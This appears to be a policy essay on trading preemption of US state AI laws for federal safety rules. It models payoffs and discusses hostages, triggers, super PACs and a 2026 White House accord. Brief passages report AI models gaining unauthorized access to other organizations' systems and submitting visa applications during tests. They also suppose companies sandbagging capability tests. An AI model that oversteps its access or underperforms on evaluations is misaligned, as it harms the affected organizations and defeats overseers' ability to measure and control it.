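In the summer of 2011, House Republicans refused to raise the federal borrowing limit without spending cuts. The Budget Control Act, which President Obama signed on August 2, raised the limit and capped annual spending. It also gave a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats until November 23 to propose further savings of $1.5 trillion over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings, automatic cuts would start in January 2013, split equally between defense and domestic programs. The law's designers expected Republicans to fear the defense cuts and Democrats to fear the domestic ones.

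The committee gave up on November 21. Republicans rejected the tax increases that Democrats wanted, and Democrats rejected large cuts to benefits without them. The automatic cuts did not raise taxes and exempted Social Security and Medicaid, so each party could protect what it cared about most by accepting the penalty. For example, a party that would lose 7 from a deal and 5 from the penalty will take the penalty.

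The cuts also fell on both parties, no matter which one had refused to compromise. They would not start for more than a year, and either party could hope to win the 2012 election and rewrite them.

Obama tried to prevent renegotiation by promising to veto any bill that simply canceled the cuts. But in January 2013 he signed a two-month delay, which also reduced the first year's cuts from $109 billion to $85 billion. The cuts took effect on March 1. Agencies put hundreds of thousands of employees on unpaid leave, and Head Start, a preschool program for poor children, lost about 57,000 places. In April, unpaid leave for air traffic controllers began to delay flights, and within a week Congress passed a law to end that leave.

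From 2014, the automatic cuts came mostly through lower caps on annual spending. Congress raised those caps four times before they expired in 2021.

| Law | Years covered | Increase in the caps |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | 2014–2015 | $63 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | 2016–2017 | $80 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | 2018–2019 | $296 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | 2020–2021 | About $320 billion |

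Each time, lifting the caps could benefit both Republicans who wanted more for defense and Democrats who wanted more for domestic programs. They paid for part of the increases by extending another set of automatic cuts, mainly to Medicare's payments to hospitals and doctors, well beyond 2021. Those cuts lasted longer partly because the people they hurt most were not in the negotiations.

The Act reduced spending for several years, which was a success for members who mainly wanted smaller budgets, but it did not produce the larger deal. The history of the caps fits the first row of the renegotiation table, where a penalty meant to hurt both sides equally ends up hurting neither.

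### Threats before a deal and hostages after it

Both budget laws used penalties as threats, to make failing to reach a deal more painful. A hostage secures a deal the parties have already made. In a trade of AI safety rules for preemption, a threat could affect whether the safety side signs, and a hostage could affect whether the preemption side keeps its side of the deal afterwards.

Suppose the preemption side can impose a loss of t a year on the safety side if it refuses to sign. The safety side should then sign if 10p − 4 is greater than −t, so the threat lowers its threshold for p to (4 − t)/10 without making the safety rules any more likely to arrive. If t is 1, the threshold is 0.3, as in the earlier calculation for the executive order. If t is 3, the safety side would sign at any p above 0.1, even though it would expect to lose almost 3 a year if p were just above that.

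It may even make them less likely. Supporters of preemption have a reason to offer a hostage when they need votes from people who distrust them, but they have less reason to offer anything if they can get those votes by threatening those people.

A threat also has to end when the other side gives in. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "stop or I'll shoot" works only on someone who believes that stopping will save him. If the administration could keep punishing states after a deal, the safety side would gain less by agreeing.

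The safety side can make threats too. Each new state law makes it more expensive for AI companies to go without a deal, but those laws no longer put pressure on the companies once Congress preempts them.

### State laws as a hostage

Under a reversal clause, the state laws would be a hostage. If the government stopped funding the federal rules, the preemption side would lose 10 a year, and the safety side would regain the 4 it had conceded. Even after renegotiation, the preemption side would lose (10 + 4)/2 = 7 a year from the breach, well above the 4 it saved. Its easiest way to regain preemption would be to fund the rules.

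The safety side would gain 4 a year if state laws returned while the federal rules stayed in force, so it would have some reason to claim a breach falsely. That is another reason to have a court or GAO decide whether a breach occurred.

Narrower preemption is a smaller hostage. Suppose a clause like the one in the FRONTIER Act gives the preemption side a benefit of only 5 a year and the safety side a loss of 2. The penalty after renegotiation is 3.5, which is not quite enough. The safety side may have to choose between keeping more state laws and getting a stronger guarantee that the federal rules will work.

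A majority in Congress that repeals the safety rules can also repeal, in the same bill, the reversal clause that penalizes repeal. The penalty is more useful against an administration that withholds money or stops enforcing the rules, because the administration can do either without a new law but would need one to remove the penalty. That suits the AI trade, where loss of funding and weak enforcement are larger risks than repeal.

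But if the president or the Commerce Secretary broke the bargain, AI companies would lose the hostage, which is preemption of state laws. The threat of that loss would deter those officials if they care what the companies want. They might not mind it at all if they are in a dispute with the largest AI companies, as the administration has been with Anthropic.

The same device could protect the preemption side by making the federal duties on AI companies lapse if a later Congress narrowed preemption. The safety side would then lose 10 a year to regain 4. But Congress would have to pass a law to narrow preemption, and that law could also remove the penalty.

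### Broadband money and lawsuits

Besides creating the Justice Department task force, the December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome.

The money comes from a $42.45 billion program to improve internet access in places with poor service. *Friendly Fire*, an essay written just before Trump signed the order, argues that the threat was aimed at the wrong states. Alaska gets $1,387 per resident, West Virginia, Wyoming, Montana and Mississippi each get more than $400, and New York gets less than $35. The states that most need the money are mostly Republican, while California, New York and Colorado, which have the most ambitious AI laws, get much less per person.

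That makes the threat weak, though not empty. California's share is still about $1.9 billion, and a small Republican state considering its first AI law might well drop it. The administration's legal authority is also doubtful. The essay notes that a federal court had just stopped it from attaching conditions to highway grants without Congress's authorization.

Broadband money would make a poor hostage for the AI trade. If Congress withheld it whenever the safety rules went unfunded, rural residents would suffer for a breach they had nothing to do with. Their senators, from both parties, would quickly vote to restore the money, as Congress did for air travelers in 2013.

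The task force's lawsuits are a cheaper threat to carry out because the federal government already employs the lawyers, and a state has to defend its law even if it expects to win. The task force can argue, for example, that a state law unconstitutionally burdens commerce with other states. *Friendly Fire* calls that argument weak because of *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions in other states.

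Once Congress had preempted the frontier safety laws, companies could challenge them without the task force's help. The task force might still sue over the laws that the deal preserved, such as those on chatbots and children, so a promise to disband it would be worth something to the safety side's allies. But the promise would not guarantee the federal rules, because the president could create another task force the next day.

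### Rival super PACs

Super PACs can threaten members of Congress more directly. Leading the Future, the pro-preemption group that Greg Brockman backs, began with more than $100 million. Safety advocates opposed to it then organized their own super PACs. According to Leicht, the two camps together had committed about $150 million by late 2025, and Leading the Future was spending $10 million on a three-week campaign for preemption. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the safety side.

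Leading the Future had a successful model in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake spent heavily against a few candidates it considered hostile, and their defeats made other politicians reluctant to oppose the industry. But Fairshake faced no comparable opponent.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leicht argues in *Failing the Future* that the attacks raised Bores's profile and brought him donations. Other moderates might conclude that fighting the super PAC was a quick way to get publicity and money. Leicht's argument did not depend on Bores winning. A threat like Fairshake's works only if politicians are sure that the spending ends careers, and money from the other side makes that hard to know. The midterms probably did not settle whether it does, since AI was rarely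 the main issue.

Leicht expected the new safety-side money to give Leading the Future a reason to back off, because the two opposing super PACs could otherwise spend against each other in every race. If each spends $10 million in the same district and the effects cancel out, both have wasted their money. This resembles repeated dealing more than an exchange of hostages, since each side must still decide each time whether to retaliate.

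Each group could deposit money, perhaps $20 million, with a neutral trustee as a hostage. It would forfeit the money to a charity if it attacked a member of Congress for voting for the deal. Attack ads are public, so a breach would be fairly easy to prove. Lawyers would have to draft the agreement carefully, because explicitly trading campaign money for a vote is a crime.

Such a deposit could secure a promise not to run attack ads, but it would be far too small to secure the safety rules. OpenAI was seeking new investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and even $100 million is less than 0.01% of that. The super PACs also do not control the agency's budget, so they would forfeit money over other people's decisions.

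### A "morally binding" accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he now prefers for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

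1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
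4. An independent committee of the board to oversee all of this and receive the auditors' reports.

The language about breaking into other systems came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord covers much of what the FRONTIER Act would require, but it creates no legal duties. Its text says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that the signatories and the White House already viewed it differently from each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted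 responsibility for safety.

Trump then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on October 4 that the task force's leaders would include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. The task force told AI companies to report such behavior and fix it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes.

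They did not specify a penalty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology and did not discuss new laws or rules.

The accord itself had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to the dates below.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
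|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make some breaches easy to see, such as a company having no auditor on December 31. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December 31 deadline by hiring an auditor who never reports. A company that misses that deadline also faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a violation that lasted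 30 days could cost a company up to $30 million.

The companies do face some informal risk if they break the accord. A signatory that ignored it would embarrass the president, whose administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated some broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deceptive business practices. Its chairman, who helps lead the task force, could try to do the same with the accord.

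None of this would follow automatically from a breach. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire any member of the commission, so he has a great deal of influence over which companies it pursues. A company the White House favors might break the accord and lose nothing, while another might suffer despite complying because it is out of favor. This gives companies an incentive to please the president, which only partly overlaps with an incentive to make their models safe.

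The accord could still make the AI trade easier, because a company that already pays for an auditor gives up less when a law requires one. If voluntary compliance cut the preemption side's loss from 4 to 3, a hostage worth 3 would be enough to make it deliver. The accord could also make a deal harder, because members of Congress who agree with Sacks may see no need for a law. By mid-February, when the task force's 120 days run out, the new Congress should at least know which companies have hired auditors, though it may not know what the auditors have found.

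## Combining the devices in an AI deal

Because the White House accord has no penalties, anyone who wants enforceable safety rules still needs a bill. That bill would have to combine several devices, since none covers every kind of breach.

In the table, "prevents" means the breach cannot happen or does the other side almost no harm. "Softens" means the breach becomes less likely or less harmful. The last column covers the preemption side's main risk, which is that a court or a later Congress takes back some of the preemption.

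| Device | Rules never passed | Rules not funded | Rules not enforced | Rules repealed or weakened | Preemption narrowed or ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | Softens | Softens | Softens, if anyone notices | Softens | Softens |
| One bill for both halves | Prevents | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Small steps | Softens | Softens | Softens | Softens until the last step | Softens |
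| Expiry date on preemption | Softens | Softens | Softens | Softens | Makes worse |
| Escrow with a reversal clause | Prevents | Prevents | Softens | Softens | Makes worse |
| Independent arbiter | Leaves open | Softens | Softens | Leaves open | Softens |
| Hostage or automatic penalty | Leaves open | Softens | Softens | Leaves open | Softens |

No device prevents repeal, because a Congress that repeals the rules can repeal the device in the same bill. Expiry dates and escrow protect the safety side against all four breaches, but they do it by making preemption easier to lose. A deal that uses them has to offer the preemption side something in return, such as a longer term or a neutral court to decide whether a breach occurred.

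### Three possible deals

- **Temporary deal:** Preemption starts at once, Congress promises safety rules in the same bill, and both halves end after three years. The June draft came close to this.
- **Matched deal:** State laws on a subject give way only when the federal rule on that subject takes effect, and they return if the government stops funding or enforcing it. The subjects are the three in the FRONTIER Act: transparency, auditing and incident reporting.
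- **Floor deal:** The federal rules are permanent and states may be stricter, as in Trahan's November revisions.

The calculation covers ten years and counts a gain in year ten the same as a gain today. It assumes that the agency needs a year to put its rules into force, that nobody renews the temporary deal, and that the matched deal's trigger catches every failure.

| Deal | Delivery probability p | Safety side | Preemption side | Who should sign |
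|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 0.3 | −6 | 27.6 | Preemption side only |
| Temporary | 0.8 | 4 | 23.6 | Both |
| Matched | 0.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 | Both |
| Matched | 0.8 | 43.2 | 43.2 | Both |
| Floor | 0.3 | 27 | −10.8 | Safety side only |
| Floor | 0.8 | 72 | −28.8 | Safety side only |

In the temporary deal, the safety side gives up 4 a year for three years and has a chance p of getting 10 a year for two years, so its expected total is 20p − 12. The preemption side's expected total is 30 − 8p. The matched deal gives each side an expected 6p a year for nine years. With the floor, the safety side gains an expected 10p a year and the preemption side loses an expected 4p a year.

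Renewal could make the temporary deal more attractive to the safety side. Suppose Congress would extend a working deal for seven more years. At p = 0.3, the safety side should then sign if it thinks there is less than about a one in three chance that Congress would also extend preemption after a breach. But it might put the chance higher if it remembers the credit reporting and internet tax cases.

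The matched deal can benefit the safety side even with a fairly poor trigger. At p = 0.3, the government fails to deliver 70 percent of the time, and the safety side loses 4 a year whenever the trigger misses a failure. The safety side still gains overall if the trigger catches more than about 36 percent of failures.

The preemption side's choice between the temporary and matched deals depends on whether it expects the rules to work. It does much better with the temporary deal at p = 0.3, but better with the matched deal at p = 0.8, unless it thinks a working temporary deal has more than about a 58 percent chance of renewal. A negotiator who says the rules will certainly arrive but insists on immediate preemption is either very confident of renewal or less sure about the rules than he claims.

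Many safety advocates would probably accept the matched deal. Bullock predicted in July that if preemption clearly covered only the subjects of the federal rules, most of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral, as would some other opponents, such as child safety advocates. Public Knowledge's endorsement of the FRONTIER Act fits that prediction. But ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* called preemption of state safeguards controversial even in the narrower bill.

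Companies are harder to predict. The matched deal would leave them under state law for the first year and perhaps longer, and would free them only from laws on frontier safety. If this relief were worth 5 a year to them instead of 10, they would gain only 1 a year when the rules worked, and they might prefer to wait for a better offer.

### Why the floor is safe for only one side

The safety side can lose from a deal only because it concedes preemption. A federal floor removes that concession, so at worst for the safety side, the federal rules fail and the state laws continue as before. But the preemption side would then not get the uniform national standard it wanted from the trade.

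Some Democrats want uniform rules too. In a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had supported the June draft, praised the FRONTIER Act for its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards".

A floor could still include something companies want, such as the FRONTIER Act's limit on federal power to restrict frontier models. At p = 0.8, the federal rules would leave the preemption side worse off by 3.2 a year, so it should accept a floor if the limit were worth more than that. After the withdrawal of Fable 5, the limit might be worth that much to Anthropic. A company on good terms with the White House would probably value it less.

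The preemption side might also accept a floor if it expected something worse without one. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith report a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology stocks in the days after the midterms, so investors seem to have taken the election seriously. But a Democratic Congress can't easily impose a floor on its own. Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill has to survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation, and sees this as a chance for a modest bill.

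Even the safety side may do better with the matched deal than with a floor. The matched deal gives companies a reason to lobby for the agency's budget, whereas under a floor they gain when the rules fail. If p were 0.3 under a floor, the safety side would expect 27 over ten years. It would expect more from the matched deal if company lobbying raised p above 0.5.

### The matched deal under a new president and Congress

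Suppose the new Congress passes the matched deal in 2027 and Trump signs it. If his Commerce Department then writes the rules slowly, state laws stay in force in the meantime. If the administration withholds the agency's money, as it did with foreign aid, the preemption lapses.

The next test comes in January 2029, when a new president and Congress take office. If both oppose the safety rules but there aren't 60 votes in the Senate to repeal them, a simple majority could still use reconciliation to cut the fines, a rescission to take back the agency's money, or the Congressional Review Act to overturn a recent rule.

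Companies would welcome all three under an ordinary preemption clause, but under the matched deal each would bring back state laws, as long as the trigger treated a rule with no penalty as no longer in force. The majority would also struggle to remove the reversal clause by the same shortcuts, because the clause has almost no effect on the budget and is not an agency rule. Eliminating the safety rules while keeping the preemption would therefore normally take 60 votes. This protection depends on the Senate following its own procedures, and in 2025 it voted to cancel California's car waiver against its parliamentarian's advice.

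The matched deal is much weaker against an administration that follows its terms but defeats its purpose. The FRONTIER Act shows two ways an administration could do this.

One way to undermine the deal is to change who has to comply. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the official in charge could raise the Act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation. This power is meant to keep the rules focused on developers whose work poses catastrophic risks, but a hostile official could use it to exempt nearly everyone. The official's office would stay open and spend its budget, and state laws would still be preempted.

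Congress could prevent this by making preemption depend on which federal rules apply to each company, as well as on the subject. A developer would be free of state audit requirements only if it had to undergo a federal audit. If the official then exempted a company from the federal rules, that company would again be subject to state law.

The other way is to set a low standard. Under the Act, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An administration that put a high enough value on economic growth or competition with China could find almost any safeguards acceptable. The Act requires GAO to report every year on whether the auditors are independent of the AI industry, and Congress could ask it to report on enforcement too. But a court would still struggle to decide whether a lenient standard counted as no enforcement.

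If a president keeps the office funded but lets it do nothing useful for a four-year term, the safety side loses 16, which cancels out the gains from almost three good years. An expiry date on each preemption would limit the damage but create more uncertainty for companies.

A Congress that favors strict regulation could also abuse the deal. Suppose state attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal duties, so the duties would still be worth 7 a year to the safety side without a working federal office. The safety side's allies in Congress could then refuse to fund the office, which would bring back state laws and leave the federal duties in place. The safety side would get 7 a year instead of 6, and the preemption side would lose everything it had bargained for.

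The drafters could discourage this by making the consequence depend on who caused the shortfall. If Congress didn't appropriate enough money, the federal duties would lapse along with the preemption, and the safety side would get 0. If Congress appropriated the money and the administration didn't spend it, only the preemption would lapse. A judge could use public budget records to tell the two cases apart. The June draft would also have reduced the problem by letting CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers.

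Under the matched deal, a president and Congress could still repeal the safety rules and the reversal clause together and keep the preemption. They would need 60 Senate votes, or a Senate majority willing to abolish the 60-vote rule.

### If AI changes greatly by 2028

The analysis so far has counted every year equally, which may be badly wrong for AI. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before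 2028.

Their main evidence came from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers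 AI agents produced.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right about how fast society changes, the ten-year payoffs are a reasonable guide. An agency could take a year to write its rules and still finish before most of AI's effects arrive. States would also keep their power over how people use AI, where many of those effects would appear.

If the AI Futures Project is right, rules that arrive in 2028 may be too late to affect the most important decisions. Suppose that after each year there is a 50 percent chance that AI has changed too much for either half of the deal to matter. The matched deal at p = 0.8 is then worth 4.8 to each side instead of 43.2. Under the temporary deal, the safety side loses 1 and the preemption side gains about 15.

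Short timelines therefore make an agreement harder to reach. The preemption side now gains three times as much from immediate preemption as from the matched deal, while the safety side should refuse immediate preemption unless p is above about 0.93. Speeding up the rules would help, because the matched deal would be worth about 9.6 to each side if the federal duties and the matching preemption both took effect the day the bill became law. Congress could do this for incident reporting by putting the duty in the statute, but audits would still have to wait for licensed auditors.

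The safety side also loses more from a three-year freeze on state laws when AI changes quickly, because states would have responded to those changes during the freeze. Suppose the stakes double each year, so the safety side loses 4, then 8, then 16 from preemption. The federal rules start in the second year, and their value depends on whether the agency keeps them up to date.

| | Safety side's loss from preemption | Value of the rules if delivered | Lowest p the safety side should accept |
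|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes stay the same | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Stakes double each year, agency updates the rules | 28 | 60 | 0.47 |
| Stakes double each year, rules stay as written | 28 | 20 | None |

Fast AI progress can make the temporary deal better for the safety side, but only if the rules keep up with the models. If they don't, the safety side should refuse the deal even if delivery is certain. Fast progress therefore makes it more valuable to give an agency broad power to revise its rules and to give Congress a way to reopen the deal.

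Lifland and colleagues think none of this would be enough, because they want an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, and none of these deals would require one. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop a particular model, but the Act might make a broader pause harder for a president to impose, because no other federal procedure would be available on the same grounds. For anyone who expects to need a pause in 2027, that clause is a more pressing concern than the preemption clause.

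### Reopening the deal on a schedule

Congress could require a review of the deal every year and promise a quick vote on any changes, with no filibuster. If Congress did nothing, the old terms would continue, whereas a sunset clause would end them. Hung suggests that Congress can also use benchmarks that adjust as conditions change and test rules in pilot programs before making them law.

That default gives the preemption side a reason to stall when the rules have become too weak for the latest models, because it can reject every update and keep preemption. If preemption lapses by default instead, the safety side can stall or demand new concessions for its vote. A milder default would let states pass laws on any subject where the review had found the federal rules out of date, until those rules were updated.

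Both sides could also time their actions around the review. Safety advocates might save their worst examples for the month before it. A company might wait until the week after it to release a powerful model or publish an alarming test result. Requiring companies to report test results as they get them would reduce this delay.

Forecasts can also change substantially between yearly reviews. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the pace in their "AI 2027" scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. The large change came in November. If Congress had reviewed a deal that August, these forecasts would have given it little reason to hurry, and the next review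 would have come nine months after the change.

### Triggers based on what AI can do

A capability trigger would reopen the deal when AI reached a specified level, so neither side would have to guess in advance when that would happen. For example, the federal statute could end preemption of state audit laws 180 days after AI became able to do most of a leading company's research, unless the agency had updated its own audit rules by then.

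It is hard to choose a measurement that both sides would trust. The AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman researcher depends on what a company would do if it had to choose between its staff and its AI, which the company has no reason to reveal. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is closer to a measurement, but METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so a trigger set at twice that rate could lead to years of litigation.

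Standard tests are easier to score, but the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe makes their results hard to interpret. A model might pass a test of checkable problems long before it could do independent research, in which case the trigger would take effect too early. A test of open-ended research would need expert judges, and each side would want to choose them.

Companies could also manipulate a test. They could give the agency a version of the model that performed badly, avoid running the test, or keep the strongest model for internal use. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research AI automates, and Lifland and colleagues used them in their forecast. If the same figures could end preemption, companies would have a reason to change how they calculate them or to stop publishing them. The safety side could manipulate the trigger too, by insisting on a test that models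 were already close to passing.

Computing power, which the FRONTIER Act uses to decide who must comply, is the easiest quantity to measure. But as training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. The Act makes this worse by letting the official in charge raise the threshold, even though safety may require lowering it.

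A scheduled review and a capability trigger would work better together, with the deal reopening at whichever came first. A company that hid its progress could then delay a reopening only until the next scheduled review. If progress jumped between reviews, as it seems to have done in autumn 2026, the trigger could reopen the deal sooner. The two sides would still need an arbiter they trusted to run the tests, and GAO or a court would be badly suited to running them.

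### Could so guarded a deal pass?

Congress has trouble passing even simple AI bills. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a relatively weak one on electricity costs. A bill with triggers, reversal clauses and a special court would give members many more reasons to object.

Bills with complicated safeguards sometimes pass. The chemicals law of 2016 had pauses, deadlines, waivers and several dates for exempting old state laws, and the House approved it 403 to 12. Legislators needed many of those details before they would vote yes. The immigration bill of 2013 also had elaborate triggers, but the House never voted on it.

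The safety side should often accept a lower chance of passage to get the matched deal. At p = 0.8, it gets 43.2 from the matched deal and 4 from the temporary one, so it should pursue the matched deal even if that is only a tenth as likely to pass. At p = 0.3, it should not want the temporary deal to pass. The preemption side has more reason to object to the matched deal's complexity. At p = 0.8, it should prefer the matched deal only if that is at least 55 percent as likely to pass as the temporary one.

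A shorter bill could keep much of the protection. At the odds used earlier, a reversal clause that covered only repeal and loss of funding was enough to make the deal worth signing for the safety side. Congress could leave out capability triggers and tests of enforcement quality, then add them at the first review.

The safety side would have to watch the last days of negotiation closely. No interest group would naturally defend a reversal clause, and negotiators could easily drop it to win over a hesitant company. Safety groups would need to say early that they would oppose the bill without the clause.

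### How much goodwill the deal needs

A fair objection is that no set of devices can make a deal work between people determined to cheat. Someone has to choose the auditors, define an incident and decide what counts as enforcement, and no statute can specify all of those decisions. A hostile official who keeps looking for gaps will find some that the drafters missed.

In the matched deal, ill will increases the share of failures that the trigger misses. The safety side can tolerate a share of up to about 64 percent at p = 0.3. If a hostile administration could hide four failures out of five, the safety side would lose about 0.4 a year and should refuse the deal. So the deal needs some goodwill, or at least indifference, from the officials who carry it out, but much less than the temporary deal, where the safety side depends on its partner for everything it is supposed to receive.

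The factions need enough goodwill to negotiate. Leicht thinks even a failed attempt would be useful, because it would get them talking again and show that safety advocates don't support every regulation or oppose every form of preemption. His view may be optimistic after Trahan's November revisions. If the factions can no longer agree on all three subjects of the FRONTIER Act, they could start with incident reporting alone.
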